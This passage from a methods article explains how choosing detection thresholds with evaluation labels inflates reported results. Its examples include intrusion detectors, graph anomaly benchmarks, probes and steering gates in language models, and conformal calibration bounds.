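Two datasets gave mixed results. On Campus, recall and the false-positive rate hardly changed, but precision fell sharply. A small rise in false alarms can cause this when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 edges are attacks and the detector catches them all, raising the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% cuts precision from 83% to 53%. A second half with fewer attacks would lower precision further, even at the same threshold. On OpTC, Pikachu caught as many attacks as before but wrongly flagged far more of the normal edges. Precision barely changed, probably because normal edges were scarce. In one test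 split that Zhao and Hassan describe, OpTC had 9,389 attack edges and 230 normal ones.

#### Lost optimism or change over time?

The AUROC values in the last column of the table help to explain the drops. AUROC has no threshold, so it can change only if the edges change. The experiment also changed the edges, because it scored only the second half.

This probably accounts for the whole result on LANL. An original recall of 66.4% and precision of 9.3% would give an F1 of 16.3%, so all three evidently fell to zero. Pikachu's AUROC on LANL also fell to zero, since the drop of 71.1 points equals its original score. A real ranking almost never has an AUROC of zero, because every attack would have to rank below every normal edge. More likely, the second half contained no labelled attacks and the software recorded the undefined results as zeros. In that case no threshold could have detected a campaign,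 and the fall from 59.6% to 0% would not be evidence against the original threshold. Zhao and Hassan warn that the distribution of attacks in LANL shaped the result, along with the protocol.

CI-2017 is much better evidence. By the same arithmetic, recall, precision and F1 are zero, but AUROC fell by only 6.2 points. So the second half did contain attacks, and Pikachu ranked them almost as well as before. Recall and false alarms fell together, which means the threshold from the first half was too high for the second.

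Luck in choosing the cutoff cannot explain a 75-point fall. Even with five positives and five negatives, such luck added only 15 points of accuracy to a useless detector, and CI-2017 has about two million events. The effective number is far smaller because edges from one attack resemble each other, but most of the fall must still come from a change in the traffic, the attacks or the scores between the two halves. The original procedure avoided the effect of that change by choosing the cutoff with labels from the test period.

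Two more measurements would separate the causes of the fall in score. The first is the score on the second half with the threshold that works best there. Comparing it with the fixed threshold's score shows how much the score drops when the threshold is chosen in advance, with the tested edges held constant. The second is a repeat of the test with attacks assigned to the two halves at random instead of by date, which would remove most of the change over time and leave the optimism from choosing a threshold with the evaluation set's labels.

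### Audits of test-label selection

Pikachu was the only one of the five detectors in that study whose threshold was chosen this way. Audits of released code have found that related practices are common, and that researchers often use the test labels to choose something other than a threshold.

In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) read the code of nine intrusion detectors that monitor the processes, files and network connections on a computer. Four used test labels directly to choose a model or threshold. Orthrus and Velox kept the checkpoint with the best test result. ThreaTrace accepted or rejected trained models by their recall and precision on the test set. MAGIC took its threshold from the test set's precision–recall curve, although the MAGIC paper describes a threshold set by the false-positive rate on harmless activity. Four others used rules that didn't use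 the attack labels. The ninth, Kairos, had fixed cutoffs in its code with no record of where they came from, and Moon and colleagues classify it as unclear.

They then measured the effect for Orthrus and Velox. They trained 40 versions of each detector on each of two datasets, saved seven checkpoints per version and applied different selection rules to the same checkpoints. The score, attack detection precision, runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how many attack campaigns a ranking exposes at each level of precision.

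| Dataset and detector | Best on the version's own test score | Best for the other 39 versions | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS, Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.257 | 0.280 |
| CADETS, Velox | 0.334 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| THEIA, Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.311 | 0.274 |
| THEIA, Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.423 |

Using the final checkpoint, which needs no labels, lowered the scores by 0.16 to 0.33 but did not change which detector was better on each dataset. The middle column shows that an earlier checkpoint is not much better in general, so most of the gain came from choosing a checkpoint separately for each version. These four cases are more extreme than usual. Across 30 configurations, the score fell in 26, but the median fall was 0.032.

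Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, studied detectors that flag unusual graphs, such as molecular structures, after training only on normal ones. The UB-GOLD benchmark compares 12 of these detectors. Its paper states that the researchers tuned settings on the test set and that the results are upper bounds, but it doesn't mention that the code also kept the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC. Choosing the checkpoint this way raised AUROC by an average of 5.12 points over nine datasets, compared with the final checkpoint of the same run (95% interval 3.97 to 6.24). The top two detectors kept their ranks without this choice, but the order below them depended on the selection rule.

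To see how much of the gain was luck, Lu and Yan chose checkpoints using half of the test graphs and measured AUROC on the other half. About half of the gain remained. That part seems to be a real improvement, but it requires labelled anomalies, and these detectors are meant for settings without them. Lu and Yan also found selection on test labels in 8 of 14 other code bases.

Neither audit covered probes, so they don't show how common the practice is in probe papers. But a probe involves at least as many choices, including the layer, the token position, the checkpoint and the threshold. Neither MAGIC nor UB-GOLD gave the rule that the software followed, so it is worth reading the code too.

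### What AUROC avoids and what it hides

AUROC uses no cutoff, so it avoids the luck that the random walk measures. But it does not protect against other kinds of selection, as the 5.12 points in Lu and Yan's study show. Researchers who try 30 layers and report the highest AUROC on the evaluation set have used its labels, just as they would have by tuning a threshold on it.

AUROC also doesn't show whether anyone could have found a working threshold in advance. On CI-2017, AUROC fell by 6.2 points while recall fell to zero.

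Another problem is that AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, but a deployed method operates at only one. If the scores of true and false answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 detects half of the false answers at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 22% at a rate of 0.1%. If one answer in 1,000 is false, about 95% of the answers flagged at the 1% rate are true. Another probe with the same AUROC but differently shaped distributions could do much better or worse at the same false-positive rate.

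Many papers therefore report recall at a stated false-positive rate, such as 1%. This is more informative, but the threshold is still transductive if the researchers choose it from the evaluation set's curve. The bias in recall is usually small when there are plenty of true answers, because the researchers choose the threshold to fix the false-positive rate, not to maximize recall. The result still doesn't show that a threshold chosen beforehand would have produced a 1% false-positive rate.

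### Fixing the threshold on a calibration set

The remedy costs some labelled data and has six steps:

1. Set aside a calibration set that shares no questions or source documents with the evaluation set. If the method will run on future data, take the calibration examples from an earlier period.
2. Write down the rule for choosing the threshold and say which judge's labels it uses.
3. Apply the rule, record the threshold, and freeze it together with the layer, the checkpoint and the direction of the score.
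4. Score the evaluation set once.
5. Repeat the calibration on other samples and report how much the results vary.
6. If a threshold chosen on the evaluation labels appears anywhere, call it an oracle threshold.

In the running example, the calibration set is the 500 answers that produced the threshold of 0.6. Judge A can label this set, because the threshold is part of the method, but judge B should not. The results should include the false-positive rate calculated from B's labels as well as from A's.

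The rule in the example fixes the false-positive rate. Another common rule is to pick the threshold with the highest F1 on the calibration set. Shire and Kim (2026) used this rule in *PIDS-Bench* for detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to override an AI system's instructions. They fixed every threshold before scoring the harder test sets, as step 3 requires. For one detector, trained five times with different random seeds, the chosen threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. This may be partly because the detectors separated ordinary examples so well that very different thresholds gave nearly the same F1. Retraining also changes the scale of the scores, so readers learn more from the spread in recall and false-positive rate than from the spread in the threshold.

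If researchers adjust the threshold after a disappointing result on the evaluation set, they have used that set for calibration and need new answers for evaluation. When labels are too scarce for a separate calibration set, they can divide the data into five parts, choose a threshold on four, score the fifth, and repeat until each part has been scored once. Because the threshold can differ each time, the combined result describes the procedure for choosing a threshold rather than any single threshold.

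#### How much the calibration sample matters

Suppose 300 of the 500 calibration answers are true, and the researchers set the threshold so that about 30 of those 300 score above it. Even if new answers are just like the calibration answers, the threshold's real false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 14%, because a different 300 true answers would have given a different threshold.

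Thresholds set at the most extreme score are less stable. Some intrusion detectors flag anything that scores higher than all N harmless examples in a calibration set. If a new harmless example is interchangeable with those, it is equally likely to hold any place in the combined ranking, so it ranks first with probability 1/(N + 1). The false-alarm rate is then about 1% with 99 calibration examples and 0.1% with 999, so researchers unintentionally set it when they choose N. When Moon and colleagues applied this rule to smaller samples of one detector's calibration data, without changing the detector or its test scores, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

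Zhao and Hassan measured the same kind of variation in Argus and Euler, two detectors whose thresholds come from a random sample of training events. They drew ten samples for each detector on each dataset. Euler's recall on Campus varied by 70.4 points between samples. On LANL, Argus detected up to 24 attack campaigns with some samples but missed them with others. Some combinations hardly varied, including Euler on CI-2017.

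They recommend choosing the calibration data once and naming the period it covers. This makes a result reproducible, but it doesn't make the threshold right for the test period. On LANL, 12.5% of the edges in their validation period were malicious, compared with 0.6% in the test period. A threshold chosen to maximise F1 or accuracy can be badly wrong after such a change, because the best threshold depends on how common positives are. A threshold based on the false-positive rate is safer against this change, provided the scores of normal examples stay the same.

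In a probe evaluation, researchers can use the original 500 answers for the main result and draw a few hundred bootstrap samples from them to show how much the results vary with the threshold. For each sample, they recompute the threshold, apply it to the evaluation set, and record the recall, false-positive rate and gain. They should report the whole range and keep the original threshold, even if another one did better.

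#### Oracle thresholds

An oracle threshold, the one that performs best on the evaluation set, is useful for diagnosis. Suppose the fixed threshold of 0.6 gives a recall of 75% at a false-positive rate of 10%, while the oracle threshold gives 79% at 12%. The small gap suggests that calibration worked and that any further improvement has to come from a better probe. If the fixed threshold caught nothing and the oracle threshold still gave 79% at 12%, the probe's ranking would be sound, and the next step would be to check the calibration data for the fault. Zhao and Hassan recommend reporting transductive thresholds for diagnosis and never as the main result. A table can give both results, with the fixed threshold first and the other column labeled "oracle".

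## Thresholds chosen from unlabelled evaluation scores

Some rules for choosing a threshold use the evaluation set's scores but not its labels. In the running example, the researchers might withhold the 100 out of 1,000 answers with the highest probe scores, whatever those scores are. A rule that fixes the number or share of flags is a quota. Withholding the top 10% puts the threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores.

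A quota sets the cutoff without using labels, so it avoids the lucky gains that can come from searching for the best one. If the probe's scores are random, the expected precision of its flags is the share of positives in the evaluation set. But the threshold is transductive, since researchers need the whole evaluation set to compute it.

Whether the method withholds an answer therefore depends on the other answers in the set, and a chatbot that answers one person at a time has no such set. Suppose an answer scores 0.62 and 80 of the 1,000 answers score higher. The answer is in the top 10%, so the method withholds it. The researchers then add 500 answers to harder questions, and 300 of those score above 0.62. Now 380 of 1,500 answers score higher, so the method prints the original answer, although neither its text nor its score has changed.

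Thresholds based on the average score have the same problem. *VUS* (2025), a paper on measuring the accuracy of anomaly detectors for data such as heart recordings, discusses thresholds set at the mean score plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose a detector gives every normal point 0 and every anomaly 1. The mean plus one standard deviation is 0.27 in a recording where 5% of the points are anomalies and 0.60 in one where 20% are. A new point scoring 0.5 would count as an anomaly in the first recording and as normal in the second.

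### When positives become rarer

A quota flags the same number of examples however many are positive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are positive, and a quota of 100 flags 70 positives and 30 negatives. Recall is then 70%, and the false-positive rate is 30 of 900, or 3.3%. If the researchers freeze this threshold instead of applying the quota to later batches, both rates should stay about the same, provided the score distributions of positives and negatives don't change.

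| Positives in the batch | Quota of 100: highest possible precision | Quota of 100: highest possible recall | Frozen threshold: flags | Frozen threshold: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 100% | 40 | 18% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100 | 70% |
| 300 | 100% | 33% | 233 | 90% |

With only 10 positives, at least 90 of the quota's 100 flags must be wrong, however good the probe is. The frozen threshold also loses precision, but it produces only 40 flags. With 300 positives, the quota misses at least 200. In a batch with no positives, the quota would produce 100 false alarms and the frozen threshold about 33.

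### A quota set to the known share of positives

Researchers often set the quota to the true number of positives in the evaluation set. Finding that number requires counting the positive labels, so the labels influence the threshold, but only through this count.

This choice makes precision and recall equal. Precision divides the number of positives flagged by the number of flags, recall divides it by the number of positives, and here those two divisors are the same. In the first batch above, both measures are 70 of 100, so F1 is also 70%. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) point out in *Anomaly Detection* that if a paper reports identical precision, recall and F1, readers can safely assume that the threshold came from the true share of positives.

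*A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) describes setting the quota to the true share as an intuitive strategy and observes that the resulting threshold is typically close to the one with the highest F1. It recommends using the highest-F1 threshold for every model so that comparisons are fair. That is an oracle threshold, chosen using the labels, so a quota based on the leaked total can come close to its result while appearing to use no labels.

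Fourure and colleagues describe how this practice arises. Many anomaly detectors train only on normal examples, which leaves the anomalies in the training half unused. Because anomalies are scarce, researchers move the unused ones into the test set. That leaves no labelled anomalies outside the test set for choosing a threshold, so researchers choose it using the share of anomalies in the test set.

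Moving anomalies from the training half to the test set also raises F1 directly. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 250 anomalies, and a random split puts half of each kind in the test set. The test set then has 125 anomalies among 5,000 examples, or 2.5%. Adding the other 125 raises this to 250 among 5,125, or 4.9%. If a detector scored examples at random and flagged as many as there were anomalies, its F1 would rise from about 2.5% to 4.9%, though the detector would be no better. F1 also rose when Fourure and colleagues added anomalies to test sets for a real detector. Their unbiased procedure leaves the training half's anomalies in place, chooses a threshold that flags as many examples in that half as it has anomalies, and applies the threshold unchanged to the test half.

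Anyone who knows that a benchmark is balanced can use the share of positives to choose a threshold without counting the labels. Villuri and colleagues didn't use a median cutoff in their logic test, but it would have accepted the right number of conclusions, because half of them were valid. Real questions aren't evenly split, so a median cutoff wouldn't generally accept the right number of them.

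Image classification methods can depend heavily on this balance. In *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers that learn each class from a few labelled images and then classify a batch of unlabelled ones together. The standard benchmarks gave every class the same number of images in each batch, and PT-MAP, the best method at the time, had this equal split built into its calculations. When Veilleux and colleagues varied the class sizes at random, PT-MAP's accuracy fell by 18% to 20% on every benchmark. The change didn't affect methods that classify each image separately, and some batch methods did worse than these. In *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) report a similar weakness in newer methods that adapt to a batch of test images. These methods helped when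 their assumptions about the batch held, such as that every class was present, but otherwise made the original model less reliable.

### Two steering methods from late 2026

Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text. Some methods steer only at certain points. A rule called a gate selects these points, and it needs a threshold.

#### A gate set on the evaluation prompts

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, steer a model where it hesitates during mathematical reasoning. They measure hesitation by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

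H = −Σ p log p

The sum is over all possible next tokens, and p is each token's probability. An entropy of 1 corresponds to about 2.7 equally likely tokens. A probe trained to rank activations by entropy provides the direction of the change, and the gate makes the change only where the entropy H is above a threshold.

Zhang and colleagues used an entropy threshold of 1 for the small model on which they developed the method. They wanted to steer about as many tokens per solution in other models, which have different entropy scales. For each model, they counted the tokens whose entropy exceeded each candidate threshold in its unsteered solutions to the evaluation problems, and chose the threshold whose counts best matched the small model's. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, a threshold of 1 would have selected an average of 48.3 tokens per solution. They chose 2, which selected 8.1.

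The paper discloses that this calibration uses the evaluation prompts and the model's solutions to them, but no correct answers. The counts also don't reveal how many solutions are right, so they leak less than a quota set to the true share of positives would. The leak probably has little effect on accuracy, but the gains are also small, at roughly half a point to one point on MATH-500 and less than 0.2 points on the easier GSM8K problems.

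The larger problem is that the threshold depends on the set of prompts. For the same Llama model, the rule gave a threshold of 2 on MATH-500 but 1.4 on GSM8K. At 1.4, the gate would have selected 24.8 tokens per MATH-500 solution, about three times as many as intended. Someone who used the method on a new kind of problem would need a collection of those problems before steering the model on the first one.

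Zhang and colleagues had already recorded the entropies in solutions to 100 training problems for each model and dataset, so they could easily have done the counting on those instead. Their strongest result doesn't depend on the counting, because it comes from the development model, which used a threshold of 1. On 5,000 MATH problems, steering raised that model's accuracy from 75.82% to 76.78%, correcting 134 wrong answers and making 86 correct ones wrong.

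#### A gate that fires far more often than positives occur

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortens a model's reasoning by steering it away from second-guessing itself at paragraph breaks. This saves tokens, but second-guessing sometimes corrects a mistake. Vitenko therefore trained a probe to predict, at each break, whether the model was about to start a check that would correct a wrong answer. When the probe's score is high enough, a gate turns steering off at that break and the next three.

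The probe's AUROC was 0.84, but only 769 of 150,501 breaks (about 0.5%) came just before a useful check. The gate fires at the 10% of breaks with the highest scores, or about 15,050 of them. Even if it caught all 769 useful checks, only 5.1% of its firings would be correct.

On held-out solutions, the gate caught 36.6% of the useful checks. If useful checks were equally rare there, about 1.9% of the gate's firings were right, nearly four times the rate for random firing. Vitenko didn't measure precision directly but acknowledges that most firings can't precede a useful check.

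The 10% refers to unsteered solutions to MATH training questions, so this cutoff isn't a quota on the evaluation set. Vitenko tested the gate on 400 questions from the MATH test set, and it fired at 12.1% of the breaks where steering could act. A quota computed on those breaks would have given exactly 10%. Vitenko doesn't specify whether the cutoff came from the questions used to train the probe or from the fifth held out to test it, but neither group included the 400 test questions. Precision has a low ceiling because the chosen firing rate is about 20 times the share of positives, and the same limit would apply to any data with so few useful checks.

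### When a quota is fair

A quota is a legitimate rule if a complete batch will also be available when the method is used. For example, a team that receives about 1,000 answers a day and can check 100 can wait until evening and check the 100 with the highest scores. The quota comes from the team's capacity, and an evaluation that uses the same rule measures the results the team would get. A precision of 10% might be acceptable on a day with 10 false answers, if the team found all of them. The evaluation batches should match the real ones in size and mix of questions, and should include days when false answers are rare. Picking the best of ten answers to one question is also fair, because the method always has all ten when it chooses.

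Quotas also help when comparing two probes. If each flags 100 of the same 1,000 examples, and one finds 70 positives and the other 60, the first has both higher precision and higher recall. Without the quota, one probe might find more positives by flagging more examples. The order could change at another quota, so comparing them at several quotas is useful. The comparison shows which probe ranks examples better at each quota, but not whether a threshold chosen in advance would have worked for either.

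Vitenko used a comparison of this kind to test the gate. The control turned steering off at random breaks, also in blocks of four, at a rate adjusted on 50 training questions to match the gate's. In the test, the gate left 27.8% of breaks unsteered and the control left 28.2%. The gate kept twice as many useful checks per solution as the control (0.48 against 0.24), but also 2.6 times as many redundant ones (7.6 against 2.9). Accuracy was 86.75% with the gate and 87.75% with the control, a difference that could be due to chance. The gate saved only 20.1% of tokens, and the control saved 29.5%. The two steered at almost the same rate, so the amount of steering can't explain the gate's poor result.

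### Setting the cutoff on one batch and scoring the next

If a method will handle examples one at a time, the researchers can test the rule as follows:

1. Compute the cutoff on one batch, for example the score that separates the top 10%.
2. Freeze it and apply it to the next batch.
3. Report the share of the new batch that it flags, together with its precision, recall and false-positive rate.

If the two batches have 1,000 independent examples each and differ only by chance, the share flagged in the second should usually be between about 7% and 13%. A result well outside that range means the scores have shifted, but explaining the shift requires labels. In the earlier table, the frozen threshold flagged 40 examples in one batch and 233 in another because the number of positives had changed, which is how a threshold should behave. It might also flag more examples because negatives have started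 to score higher, which would be a fault.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports a test like this for a probe connected with memorised text. The cutoff was the 90th percentile of the probe's scores on the Pile, a large collection of documents. The probe's scores exceeded it at 10% of positions in other text from the Pile, as intended, but the rate was 3.8% on answers containing many numbers and 12.7% on instructions from a collection of chatbot conversations. The paper states that these are not false-positive rates, because nobody had labelled which positions involved memorised text.

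Vitenko's gate is another example. Its cutoff was meant to fire at 10% of breaks but fired at 12.1% on new questions. The test questions were harder on average, and the steering changed the activations that the probe read later.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) studies detectors of attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. It uses "calibration transfer" to mean a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate on new harmless traffic. Researchers often calibrate such detectors on curated sets of harmless instructions, which can differ greatly from what real users type. The second batch should therefore come from the setting where the method will run, because a random half of the same benchmark is too easy a test.

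Fixing the threshold at a preset percentile does not necessarily change which method looks best. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) first reported F1 scores with thresholds informed by the evaluation labels, then repeated the comparison using the 95th and 99th percentiles of scores from separate, fault-free data. The same model had the best F1 per system at both percentiles. The detector's operator still has to choose between the percentiles based on how many false alarms are acceptable.

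### A cutoff above 512 negative examples

Another option is to set the cutoff at the highest score among a group of negative calibration examples. The cutoff then doesn't depend on the evaluation set or on how many positives it contains.

Belay (2026) used this rule in *Towards Computational Provenance* for a detector that looks for a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. The pattern shows which internal state the model passed through. Belay generated 512 calibration examples without the pattern, recorded the detector's highest score on each, and set the cutoff at the largest of these scores. Later outputs had to score strictly above the cutoff to count as detections.

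By the ranking argument in the previous section, a new negative comparable to the 512 old ones exceeds the cutoff with probability at most 1/513, or about 0.2%. Belay applied the same argument to a second kind of error, in which the detector finds the pattern of the wrong state. The chance of either error is at most the sum of the two bounds, 2/513, or about 0.4%.

The main assumption is that the examples are "comparable", which statisticians call exchangeable. Every order of the 513 examples must be equally probable, so that only chance distinguishes the new one. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) likewise requires the negatives in its test data to be exchangeable with the calibration data. Harder questions, a different group of users or an updated model can break exchangeability. So can the method itself, if it changes how the model writes after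 the researchers have collected the calibration examples. Belay therefore describes the bound as a guarantee for the setting tested, not as a universal false-positive rate.

Even if the assumption holds, 1/513 is an average over all possible calibration samples, and the false-positive rate for the sample the researchers drew may be higher or lower. With 512 independent examples, one sample in twenty would give a cutoff whose false-positive rate is above 0.58%, three times the average. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) develops stricter cutoffs whose false-positive limits hold with high probability for the particular sample drawn, but they detect fewer real positives.

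Errors on new examples are also correlated because they all depend on the same calibration sample, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If the 512 scores are low by chance, every new negative is more likely to exceed the cutoff. Among 1,000 new negatives, the expected number of false alarms is about two. The chance of at least one is the chance that the highest of all 1,512 scores belongs to a new example, which is 1,000/1,512, or 66%. If the errors were independent, it would be about 86%. The expected number is the same in both cases, so the shared sample makes it more likely to see either no false alarms or several.

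The guarantee doesn't cover recall, which a single mislabelled example can ruin. In the running example, 60 of the 600 answers that judge A marked true were really false, so a calibration set of 512 answers that A marked true would include about 51 false ones. A good probe would give many of those high scores, and one of them would probably set the cutoff. On average, at most one in 513 new answers that A marks true would still score above the cutoff, but the probe would miss most false answers. Before using the maximum as a cutoff, the researchers should have a person check the highest-scoring calibration examples without seeing the scores or A's verdicts. These examples should be mixed with others so that the person can't tell which ones scored highest. If the person finds false answers among them, removing only those would bias the cutoff downwards, because nobody would have checked the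 rest. Labelling a fresh calibration sample in full would be safer.
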